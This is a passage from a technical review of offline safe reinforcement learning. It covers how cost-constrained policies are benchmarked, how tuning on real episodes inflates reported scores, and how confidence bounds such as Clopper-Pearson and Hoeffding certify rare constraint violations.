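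| Algorithm | How it handles costs | Robot tasks over the limit, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| BC-All | Imitates the whole log and ignores costs | 22 |
| BC-Safe | Imitates only logged episodes within the limit | 6 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a target return and a target cost | 15 |
| BCQ-Lag | Cost critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 22 |
| BEAR-Lag | Cost critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 24 |
| CPQ | Cost critic that penalises unfamiliar actions | 18 |
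| COptiDICE | Reweighted logged costs with an upper bound | 21 |

The two Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit about as often as BC-All, which ignores costs. The results for CPQ also show that a cautious critic can be inconsistent. Its policies' costs averaged 12.5 times the limit on one navigation task. On the driving tasks they averaged only 6% of the limit, but the policies earned less than the lowest return on the benchmark's scale.

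*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes this inconsistency to cost critics that predict too low a cost on some tasks and too high a cost on others. The results fit that explanation, since BC-Safe has no cost critic and did best, but BC-Safe also stays close to logged behaviour, which protects it from other kinds of error. The results include the costs the policies incurred but not the costs the critics predicted, so they don't show how large the critics' errors were.

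Episode length also seems to matter. Two groups of tasks include a car that must drive in a circle without leaving a safe zone, with almost the same rules. In the group with shorter episodes, CPQ's cost averaged 0.33 times the limit. In the group with longer episodes and shorter time steps, it averaged 2.29 and 2.69 times the limit on two versions of the task. A cost critic's errors can accumulate over more steps in a longer episode. However, BC-Safe's cost also rose, from 0.84 to 1.38 and 3.38 times the limit, so the critic can't be the whole explanation.

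The researchers also relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, to imitate logs in which dangerous behaviour happened to go well. Several algorithms then performed much worse, including CPQ on the SafetyGym tasks. Smaller logs also led to higher costs for most algorithms.

The benchmark averages normalised costs across limits, so an algorithm can count as safe even if it violates one of them. Suppose an algorithm's policies have average costs of 15, 16 and 20 under limits of 10, 20 and 40. The normalised costs are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.93, so the algorithm counts as safe although it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%. Averaging over episodes also hides how often individual episodes exceed the limit.

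### Newer methods and tighter limits

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) reports much lower costs on the same 38 tasks with the same protocol. Its method, BCRL, drops the Lagrange multiplier. It first trains a cost critic, ignoring rewards, to predict the lowest future cost still achievable after each action. The policy then tracks a budget, which starts at the cost limit and shrinks as the policy incurs costs. It trains only on actions whose lowest achievable cost fits within the remaining budget. In random environments, the method instead tracks the gap between the budget and this lowest cost, because an unlucky outcome could otherwise leave the policy with no permitted action.

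This cost critic is trained without the reward-seeking policy, so the two can't destabilise each other. But the proof that the policy stays within the limit assumes the lowest achievable costs are known exactly. If the critic estimates an action's lowest cost as 8 when it is really 14, the action still passes the test for a budget of 10.

BCRL's normalised costs averaged 0.57 on the SafetyGym tasks, 0.67 on the other robot tasks and 0.81 on the driving tasks, all below the limit of 1. Another recent method, CAPS, switches between policies trained in advance with different balances of reward and cost. Its averages for the same groups were also below the limit, at 0.76, 0.86 and 0.54. But a method can average below the limit over a group of tasks and still exceed it on one of them, as CAPS did on a task with a flying drone, where its cost averaged 2.91 times the limit.

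Chemingui and colleagues tested a stricter limit of 5 on the eight robot tasks outside SafetyGym. The table compares their results with the original results, which used limits of 10, 20 and 40 on the same tasks.

| Algorithm | Tasks over the limit, original limits | Tasks over the limit, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| CDT | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
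| CPQ | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| COptiDICE | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Under the stricter limit, BC-Safe went from the safest of these algorithms to one of the least safe. A strict limit leaves fewer safe episodes to imitate, and a small departure from them uses up a larger share of the limit. An algorithm's safety under one limit is therefore a poor guide to its safety under a stricter one.

Only O3SRL, the paper's own method, kept its average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. It chooses among five fixed values of $\lambda$ instead of adjusting the multiplier continuously. For each value it tries, it multiplies the cost by $\lambda$, subtracts the result from the logged rewards, and briefly trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the modified data. A bandit algorithm, which is a rule for choosing repeatedly between uncertain options, then picks the next value. This avoids a separate off-policy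 evaluation of the cost in every round.

On the drone task, O3SRL's cost averaged 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three random seeds. Since costs can't be negative, those figures are possible only if two of the three policies had almost no cost and the third averaged about twice the limit. A team that trained and deployed only one policy could have ended up with the third, even though the algorithm's average was under the limit.

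### Logs without any violations

Real logs are often much less informative about costs than those in DSRL. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give the example of a supervisor who stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, so the log ends just before each collision would happen. In the last logged states, the robot hasn't violated any constraint, but its momentum would make a collision unavoidable without the supervisor.

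If every logged cost in a dataset is zero, a cost critic that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, both on the training data and on any episodes held out from it. Its cost estimate for every policy is also 0, which meets any limit. If the limit is positive, a Lagrange multiplier would fall until the constraint had no effect.

Xue and colleagues tested existing methods on data like this by removing the unsafe data from the logs of 17 SafetyGym tasks. They trained soft-constraint methods with a cost limit of 0 and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode. The six methods were each safe on zero to three of the tasks. CCAC, which uses conservative cost estimates, had the worst result, with an average cost of about 970 per episode on one running robot.

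The researchers' own method, PROCO, adds knowledge that the log lacks. They prompt a language model to turn a written description of the constraint into a cost function that is stricter than the description. They then check that the function flags all of 100 unsafe examples but only a moderate share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model generates another.

PROCO then trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the log and simulates short episodes from logged states, adding noise to the policy's actions. It keeps the episodes that violate the new cost function and learns from them which logged states lead to violations, using the most pessimistic model in the ensemble for each prediction.

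The approach depends on the written description, the dynamics models and the 100 unsafe examples, so it still needs some violations to work. Policies were much less safe without the checks on the cost function. Longer simulations also made policies less safe on navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. This is consistent with model errors compounding over a simulated episode.

Xue and colleagues also tested PROCO's safety estimates for individual states by comparing them with those of a model trained on a large amount of additional unsafe data. They found almost no states that PROCO classified as safe and the other model classified as unsafe. This tests the estimates more directly than a policy's final cost does, but the reference is another learned model rather than what happened in those states.

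Adding PROCO to three existing methods raised the number of safe tasks, out of 17, from 2 to 8, from 1 to 12 and from 0 to 15. For the method that became safe on 15 tasks, however, the average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. These policies were meant to reach zero cost, but that method's average cost rounded to zero on only two of the 17 tasks.

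## Running the policy in the real environment, and counting the episodes used for tuning

Researchers found the errors in the preceding estimates by running policies and comparing the results with the predictions. A team can also evaluate a policy directly with such runs. In a held-out rollout, the frozen policy acts in the real environment, which returns the next state, reward and cost for whatever action the policy takes.

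Running the policy in the real environment solves the problem of missing actions. In the A/B example, one real episode is enough to show that going left at B earns no reward. The average return over real episodes is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi)$ and requires no critic, dynamics model or behaviour probabilities. The remaining error comes from chance differences between episodes and shrinks with more episodes.

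### What to fix before the first episode

The estimate is unbiased only if nobody uses the results to decide which policy, episodes or measure to report. A team should therefore make these choices in advance.

The policy includes the rule for turning the network's output into an action. A network that outputs a probability for each action can either sample an action or always take the most likely one, and the two rules can have different expected returns. In the implementations by Jackson and colleagues, implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a policy that samples actions around a mean, but the evaluation always uses the mean action.

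The starting states should match those the policy will face in use. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) fix a single starting state for each task and random seed, so their scores measure how well a policy does from that state.

A team also needs to set the number of episodes and their random seeds in advance, or it may be tempted to repeat a disappointing test. A policy that succeeds half the time has a 17% chance of succeeding in at least seven of ten episodes. If the team discards a result below seven and runs ten more episodes, its chance of reporting at least seven successes rises to 31%.

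Papers often report a normalised score, on which 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of an expert, but the score depends on which expert they use. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) defines the expert as whatever produced the log, while an older benchmark, D4RL, uses a fixed expert for each environment. Suppose a random policy earns 10, the logged episodes average 60 and the fixed expert earns 110. A policy that earns 60 scores 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second.

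A simulator counts as the real environment only for claims about that simulator. A high return on the simulated Hopper is only indirect evidence about any physical robot, and the score may not carry over even to another version of the same software. Omi and colleagues therefore warn against copying scores from earlier papers. The dataset library they used sometimes left out processing steps, such as resizing images or stacking several video frames, and they had to restore these before testing their policies.

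### How tuning turns a test into training data

Suppose a team trains 20 policies with different settings, runs each for 10 episodes and reports the best result. Unknown to the team, every policy succeeds exactly 70% of the time. Any one of them has only a 2.8% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is 44%. If $F(k)$ is the probability that a single policy succeeds at most $k$ times out of 10, the expected number of successes for the best-looking policy is

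$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\big(1 - F(k)^{20}\big) \approx 9.4$$

The team would therefore report a success rate of about 94% on average, even though all 200 episodes were run in the real environment. Running each policy for 100 episodes would reduce the expected best score to about 78%, but would take 2,000 episodes.

A less demanding remedy is to choose a policy, run fresh episodes with it, and report only those. Their average success rate would be 70%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the same two-stage approach for choosing settings, usually with many more random seeds in the second stage. It adds that the fresh runs correct the reported score but not the choice, since the first stage may have picked the wrong setting. If the team switches to the runner-up because of the fresh result, those episodes also count as tuning data.

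According to Jackson and colleagues, many offline reinforcement learning papers report performance after extensive tuning in the target environment and treat the tuning as a technical detail. Researchers then train the policies on logged data but choose among them using real episodes, which they may not count.

Two papers from May 2026 illustrate current practice. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* studies methods that continue learning online after offline training. For tasks without published settings, it tries three values of each method's main setting and reports the best result. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tunes on two representative tasks in each domain, using four seeds. Scores on the tuned tasks can still be inflated, but the other tasks in each domain offer a fairer test.

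Using one hyperparameter setting for several environments also reduces the performance lost when noisy results lead to a poor choice. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how far the chosen setting's true performance fell short of the best available. With ten or fewer seeds, tuning separately for each environment made this shortfall several times larger than choosing a single setting for all of them. The experiment used an online algorithm, but offline algorithms pose the same selection problem.

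### Rankings that change with the budget

Tuning also affects comparisons between algorithms, because an algorithm with more settings gets more chances at a high score. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) proposes reporting performance for a range of online evaluation budgets, meaning the number of policies a team can try in the real environment.

The estimate for each budget is the expected value of the best policy tried. Suppose an algorithm yields three policies with values of 20, 50 and 80. A team that tries one at random gets 50 on average. If it tries two, the better one has a value of 50, 80 or 80, depending on the pair, for an average of 70. If it tries all three, it gets 80. A single round of tuning provides the data for the whole curve of expected value against budget.

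They applied this to results that Qin and colleagues released for the simulated Hopper. PLAS keeps the policy's actions close to those in the log, and BREMEN trains policies in learned dynamics models.

| Algorithm | Settings available | 1 policy tried | 3 policies tried | 8 policies tried | All tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
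| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| Critic-regularised regression | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

A team that can try only one to four policies would do better, on average, with plain imitation than with conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL's typical policy is no better than a typical imitation policy, but its best policy is excellent, so CQL leads by a wide margin in the last column, the only one a conventional results table would contain.

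The results in the last column also depend on how much each algorithm was tuned, as well as how good it is. On another task, BCQ led until PLAS had 14 settings to choose from and overtook it. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore gave every algorithm the same number of settings in their experiments on energy management, share trading and an industrial control problem. Behaviour cloning was again competitive when the budget was small.

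These curves assume that trying a policy reveals its value accurately. In the new experiments, each value was an average over 100 episodes and three seeds, so a budget of four policies could require hundreds of episodes. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also acknowledge that their measure ignores the risk of running the tests. The score depends only on the best policy tried, regardless of any harm the others did.

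### A budget counted in single episodes

Jackson and colleagues count episodes instead of policies. They first distinguish four settings that papers had often confused:

| Setting | Trained offline | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One policy | No interaction | The policy stays fixed |
| Selection before deployment | Several policies | A limited number of test episodes to choose one | The chosen policy stays fixed |
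| Selection after deployment | Several policies | No interaction | The team switches between policies according to their results |
| Offline-to-online | One policy | Limited interaction | The policy continues to learn from new data |

They found that most papers implicitly use selection before deployment, so they designed their test for that setting. They also define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each of its settings. Otherwise, researchers could choose a new range for every dataset and in effect compare a different method each time.

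Their protocol simulates many teams tuning the same method:

1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the method's range, and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for a large number of episodes, and record each return. The average serves as the policy's true value.
3. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random to represent one team's candidates.
4. Let a bandit algorithm choose which candidate to test next. It favours policies with high average returns so far, with a bonus for those it has tested little. Each test reveals one recorded return.
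5. After each test, note the true value of the policy that the bandit currently rates highest.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 500 simulated teams, and average the results.

None of the ten algorithms did consistently well across the nine datasets. ReBRAC, an actor-critic method that penalises departures from the logged actions, was the best at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL was on four. TD3-AWR, which combines the two, did better than ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and better than IQL on seven.

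Some of the curves dipped, meaning that extra test episodes made the chosen policy worse for a while. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call distractor policies. When they trained many ReBRAC policies on one Hopper dataset, a group of them had lower average returns than the best policies but higher maximum returns, so a single lucky episode can make one of them look like the best.

Suppose four of a team's eight candidate policies always return 70. The other four are distractors, which return 100 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 58. If the team tests only one policy and chooses it, the choice has a 50% chance of being a distractor and an expected true value of 64. After testing each policy once, the team will choose a distractor if any of the four returned 100, which happens 76% of the time, so the expected true value of its choice falls to about 61.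 Further tests of the same policies would gradually reveal the distractors' lower averages.

The dip was larger when the simulated teams had more candidates, so Jackson and colleagues recommend limiting the number of policies based on how many episodes are available. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's curves can't show this effect because they assume that a team learns each policy's value exactly, in which case trying another policy never leads it to choose a worse one.

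*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) applied the protocol to a new method on a simulated maze task. With one test episode, the new method's expected success rate was 65%, compared with 53% for the best of three older methods that the researchers had tuned for the task. One episode is too few to tell good settings from bad ones, so the result suggests that a typical setting of the new method works well. Tuning with more than 35 episodes brought little further gain.

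The protocol is mainly for comparing methods in simulators, because step 2 requires many episodes from every policy. A team with a physical robot would see only the returns from its own tests. Those returns would overstate the chosen policy's performance, as happened with the 20 equal policies, so the team would still need fresh episodes after choosing.

### What changes when every algorithm is well tuned

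Omi and colleagues instead tuned every algorithm heavily. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms as well as their scores. Across 49 datasets, BCQ did better than IQL when both used published settings or the closest available, but IQL did better after tuning. This was true on both of the study's summary measures, the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the normalised scores, which limits the influence of extreme results. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below the expert's score, counting any score above the expert's as zero shortfall.

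Omi and colleagues estimate that trying 25 to 50 settings gives most of the improvement in continuous control, where actions are numbers such as joint forces, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. In Atari games, where actions are discrete, the ranking settled within about 25 settings while the best scores kept rising.

At 100 episodes per setting, trying 25 to 50 settings takes 2,500 to 5,000 real episodes. If a robot needs two minutes per episode, that is 83 to 167 hours of continuous operation for each algorithm. The tuned rankings are therefore most relevant to teams with a good simulator or tests that run very quickly, while Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's small-budget results are closer to the situation of most other teams.

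The choice of datasets can also decide which algorithm wins. ACT, which imitates the logged data by predicting short sequences of actions, ranked first on the full set of 57 continuous-control datasets. But when the researchers searched 8,000 random subsets of 10 to 20 datasets, they found some where the clear winner by both measures was BCQ or the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target return. These subsets had 10 and 12 datasets, about as many as earlier papers had used.

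Such conflicts also arise without a deliberate search. In random subsets of ten datasets, an algorithm other than ACT won by both measures 25% of the time, compared with 15% for 20 datasets. Jackson and colleagues used a similarly small sample of nine datasets, although they chose them for variety.

The source of the logged behaviour also matters. Omi and colleagues grouped datasets by whether the behaviour came from people, hand-written programs, reinforcement learning, imitation, or a mixture of planning and reinforcement learning. They then compared algorithm rankings between groups using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's. The average correlation was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. An algorithm's success on logs from trained programs is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on logs from people.

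The tuned scores could be inflated because they come from settings that did well in the same test episodes. The researchers limited this by averaging the scores of the top quarter of settings instead of reporting only the best one. They also chose a strong setting for each algorithm and dataset and trained it again with five new seeds. The new summary scores were nearly identical to the old ones, and the rank correlation $\tau$ between the new and old rankings was 0.94 or 0.83, depending on the measure.

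### Training seeds and test episodes

Two sources of randomness affect these results. Episodes of the same policy differ because the starting state and the environment vary. Each training run also produces a different policy, even from the same log and settings, because the random seed changes the network's initial weights and the order of the data.

More test episodes reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Let $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ be the standard deviation of true values between training runs, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation of returns between episodes of one policy. If a researcher trains $m$ policies and runs each for $n$ episodes, the variance of the overall average, as an estimate of what the algorithm typically achieves, is

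$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{mn}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 between the values of policies trained by the same algorithm, and 20 between the returns of a single policy's episodes. Running one policy for 400 episodes estimates that policy's value with a standard error of 1, but estimates the algorithm's average value with a standard error of about 10. Training five policies and running each for 80 episodes uses the same number of episodes and reduces the second standard error to 4.6.

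The spread between runs can be far larger than this. Jackson and colleagues trained MOPO five times on one Hopper dataset, and its normalised scores averaged 46.6 with a standard deviation of 51.1, on a scale where the expert scores 100. ReBRAC's scores on the same dataset averaged 101.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

A team about to deploy a policy needs many episodes of that policy and can ignore how other training runs would have turned out, but a researcher recommending an algorithm needs several training runs. If the team later retrains its policy on a larger log, it must test the new policy.

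Tuning can also overfit to the training seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on these seeds, and recommended testing the chosen settings on different ones. But more seeds can't make up for trying too few settings. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied by similar amounts between settings and between seeds.

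### When real episodes are expensive or dangerous

Testing one finished policy in the real environment takes far fewer episodes than learning there by trial and error, but it still requires some of the experiments that offline reinforcement learning exists to avoid. Even a few episodes can be unacceptable if a bad policy could injure someone. Several approaches reduce the number of episodes or the harm they can cause.

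A team can use FQE to pick a few candidates and test only those. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared FQE with spreading the available test episodes evenly over 50 to 200 candidates. In their simulated tasks, taking the policy with the highest FQE estimate worked better at every budget they considered, because one or two episodes per policy gave estimates that were too noisy. But Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that a random shortlist could do as well as one based on offline estimates when the budget was small.

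**Active selection.** Konyushkova and colleagues combine offline estimates with real episodes, using the results so far to choose which policy to run next. For each policy, their method averages the FQE estimate and the observed returns, giving more weight to the more reliable source. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for FQE's errors and 20 for the returns of single episodes. The FQE estimate then gets the same weight as the average of four episodes. If the FQE estimate is 60 and four real episodes average 80, the combined estimate is 70.

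The method also assumes that policies with similar actions have similar values. It measures the average difference between two policies' actions on logged states, so testing one policy also changes the estimates for policies that act similarly. It then tests the policy whose estimated value plus an uncertainty bonus is highest. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly affected its results in one simulated domain, probably because many of the added policies behaved alike.

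Konyushkova and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that stacks objects, using 20 of 36 policies in each experiment. FQE already ranked these policies very well. Active selection found better ones after fewer than 200 tests, but each test was five stacking attempts, so the improvement could take nearly 1,000 attempts.

Active selection can do worse with a poor offline estimate than with none. It treats errors in the estimates as random noise around the true value, but FQE can systematically overrate policies that act differently from the logged data. The first real episodes then go to the policies with the most inflated estimates, which may also be the most dangerous to run.

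Bozkurt and colleagues use part of the budget to improve the policies. Their method trains 16 candidates offline, then repeatedly picks one to fine-tune and test by forecasting its progress. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy that fine-tuning any candidate could have produced, the best candidate without fine-tuning averaged 28.6. Fine-tuning one candidate chosen at random gave 64.3, dividing the budget equally among all 16 gave 63.1, and their method gave 82.3.

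This budget was large, however, allowing a million real transitions per task, at least as many as each log contained. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 160,000 transitions and found this enough to evaluate every candidate reliably. It cautions that testing all candidates equally could fail with more candidates or fewer interactions.

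Konyushkova and colleagues point out that a team can try a recommender system's policy on a small fraction of users. The team can then expand the release if the results are good. For robots, they assume that a safety controller stops any dangerous behaviour and ends the episode early, which lowers the return and discourages further tests of that policy. Such a controller works only if stopping is itself safe. A robot arm can usually be stopped, but stopping a drug treatment doesn't undo the doses a patient has already received.

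If a supervisor takes over in 5 of 100 episodes and all 100 end well, the success rate measures the policy and the supervisor together. A cautious evaluator would count the five interventions as failures, since nobody knows how those episodes would have ended without the supervisor. If the early stages include only easy conditions, such as quiet hours or mild cases, their results apply only to those conditions.

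A team can avoid tuning in the target environment by choosing its settings elsewhere. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of configurations for each algorithm on one group of environments, then used the median value of each setting on other environments. On 25 environments not used to choose the settings, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the transferred settings achieved about half of that gain without using any episodes from the target environment.

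Zhao and Chen similarly use one configuration for each domain, such as locomotion or mazes, instead of tuning each task by its returns. They also report the score an IQL user would get by looking at the test returns and then choosing the best of several critics for each task and seed. Choosing in hindsight raised the average normalised score by about four points per task in all three domains. Part of that gain comes from settings that suit the task better, and part comes from lucky test results. Separating the two would require running the chosen policies for new episodes.

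## Confidence bounds on return and on constraint satisfaction

Fresh episodes of a fixed policy give an unbiased estimate of its expected return or cost, but an estimate from a small sample can be far from the true value. Confidence bounds account for this error. For example, a method that computes 95% upper bounds on a policy's expected cost will put the bound below the true value in at most 5% of tests. Showing that a policy meets a cost limit requires an upper bound, while showing that it achieves a given return requires a lower one.

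### Average cost and rare violations

Suppose a policy has a cost of 5 in 95% of its episodes and 100 in the other 5%. Its average cost is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75, so it meets a limit of 10 on expected cost, even though one episode in twenty reaches ten times the limit. Conversely, a policy with a cost of 0 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest rarely exceeds the limit, but its average cost is 20. A team therefore has to decide whether to show that the average cost is below the limit or that few episodes exceed it.

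A short test can miss the costly episodes. The chance that 20 episodes of the first policy include none of them is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The team would then see 20 identical costs of 5 and might conclude that the policy is well within the limit on both counts. The DSRL benchmark also runs each policy for 20 episodes, and its safety criterion uses only average costs.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

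For a claim about how often episodes exceed the limit, the team only needs to record whether each one did. The Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, uses the number of violations $k$ in $n$ independent episodes. It is the violation probability $p$ at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j} = \delta$$

For a 95% bound, $\delta$ is 0.05. If the true violation probability were higher than the solution $p$, so few violations would be even less likely. With no violations, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n = \delta$, so the upper bound is

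$$p = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

Twenty episodes without a violation give a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the probability that an episode violates the constraint. Lowering the bound below 5% takes 59 such episodes, and lowering it below 1% takes 299. The bound requires no assumption about the size of the costs because it depends only on the number of episodes and how many had violations.

Experiments on physical robots usually include far fewer trials than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers on robot hands. Among the 39 that give the number of real trials per task or condition, the median is 15. Even if all 15 trials succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 18%.

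Each violation raises the number of episodes needed. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculated how many it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

A test that allows no violations is short, but good policies often fail it. A policy that violates the limit in 1% of episodes has a fifth of the violation rate that a 5% requirement allows, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation. Running 181 episodes and accepting up to four violations also supports the claim that the violation rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, and this policy would pass that test 96% of the time. The team has to choose between the two tests before running any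 episodes.

GS and colleagues designed their procedure for a company that buys a policy from a supplier and can't inspect how it works. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or if the episode's total cost exceeds a budget of 100. Counting both prevents a policy from passing by ending every episode early to avoid violations, or by ignoring costs to reach its goals. They tested policies trained by trial and error in simulators, running each for 10,000 episodes and accepting it if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. In the table, TRPO and PPO are two standard training algorithms, and "Lag" marks versions with a Lagrange multiplier for costs.

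| Task and policy | Missed goal | Exceeded budget | Either failure | Upper bound | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | No |
| Running robot, TRPO-Lag | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Yes |
| Point robot, PPO-Lag | 5.80% | 2.02% | 7.75% | 8.38% | No |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lag | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Yes |
| Car, TRPO-Lag | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | No |

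The first policy would pass a test of task performance alone, and PPO-Lag a test of costs alone. The car policy narrowly failed because its observed failure rate was below 5% but the upper bound on that rate was not. Its average cost was 28.9, far below the budget of 100, but 3% of its episodes exceeded the budget.

The bound also depends heavily on the budget. The Lagrangian policies had trained with a limit of 25 on their average cost, a quarter of the test budget. When GS and colleagues lowered the budget for a single episode to 25, the upper bound on the car policy's failure rate, averaged over nine test conditions with small disturbances, rose from about 5% to 46%.

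### Bounding an average

An average is harder to bound, because a single rare episode can change it a lot. Hoeffding's inequality deals with this by using the range of possible outcomes. If every episode's cost must lie in a range of width $R$, and $\bar C$ is the average over $n$ independent episodes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \bar C + R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

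For a lower bound on expected return, the team subtracts the same margin from the average return. Reducing the margin to $m$ takes $R^2\ln(1/\delta)/(2m^2)$ episodes. Doubling the range $R$ quadruples the number of episodes needed, and so does halving the gap between the observed average and the limit.

The range has to come from knowledge of the task, such as a cost of at most 1 per step over at most 1,000 steps. The largest cost seen in the test isn't a safe substitute, because in the example with 20 identical costs of 5, it would suggest that the costs don't vary.

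Hoeffding's bound assumes the worst about how costs vary within the range. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance, $s^2$, and is often much tighter when most episodes have similar costs. In one standard form,

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \bar C + \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The range still appears, but in a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose the limit is 10, and a policy's test episodes have an average cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The number of episodes needed for a 95% upper bound of 10 or less depends on the highest cost an episode could have:

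| Highest possible cost | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 47 |
| 100 | 600 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 59,915 | 1,792 |

The observed costs are equally good in all three rows. Raising the highest possible cost from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of episodes required by a hundred for Hoeffding's bound and by about nine for the Bernstein bound. When the range of possible costs is narrow, Hoeffding's bound needs fewer episodes because the Bernstein bound must also allow for error in the estimated variance.

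The policy with a true average of 9.75 would be much harder to approve, because its highest cost is 100 and its average is only 0.25 below the limit. If the sample average and variance matched the true values, approval would require about 240,000 episodes with Hoeffding's bound and about 57,000 with the Bernstein bound. A team would do better to look for a policy with a larger margin.

A wide assumed range of returns can make a bound useless, as GS and colleagues' results show. Their accepted policy for the point robot had an average return of 21.72 over 10,000 episodes, but Hoeffding's lower bound was −278.27. The gap of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000 for the return of one episode. If they could have justified a range of 100, the gap would have been only 1.5. On the running robot, the average return was about 2,881, so the same gap left a useful lower bound of 2,581.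 The bound limits only the average, and single episodes can fall below it, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward a policy would receive.

Many evaluations instead use a bound based on Student's t-distribution, which doesn't require a known range. It treats the sample average as normally distributed, an approximation that improves with more episodes but can be poor when rare episodes account for much of the cost. In the 36% of cases where a sample of 20 episodes includes no high-cost ones, the sample standard deviation is zero and the 95% upper bound is 5, well below the true average of 9.75. With 59 episodes, the bound is still too low about 20% of the time, four times the stated 5% error rate.

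### Testing several policies or conditions

These bounds assume that the team chose the policy before the test. Suppose it tests 20 candidates for 59 episodes each, and every candidate has a true violation rate of 5%. Each has a 4.8% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one does is 63%. If the team deploys a candidate with no violations and quotes the usual bound, the stated 95% confidence is wrong for the same reason that tuning inflates a return: the team used the same episodes to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

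The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of claims. With 20 candidates, each bound must hold with a probability of 99.75% for all of them to hold together with a probability of at least 95%. This raises the number of clean episodes from 59 to 117 per candidate, or 2,340 in total. With Hoeffding's bound, the number of episodes per candidate is exactly twice that for a single candidate. The number per candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding more raises it only a little, but the total still grows faster than the number of candidates.

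As with tuning, choosing one candidate first and testing only that one usually requires fewer fresh episodes. If it completes 59 new episodes without a violation, the ordinary bound applies, however the team chose it. Testing the runner-up after the first candidate fails adds a second claim, which needs a correction planned in advance.

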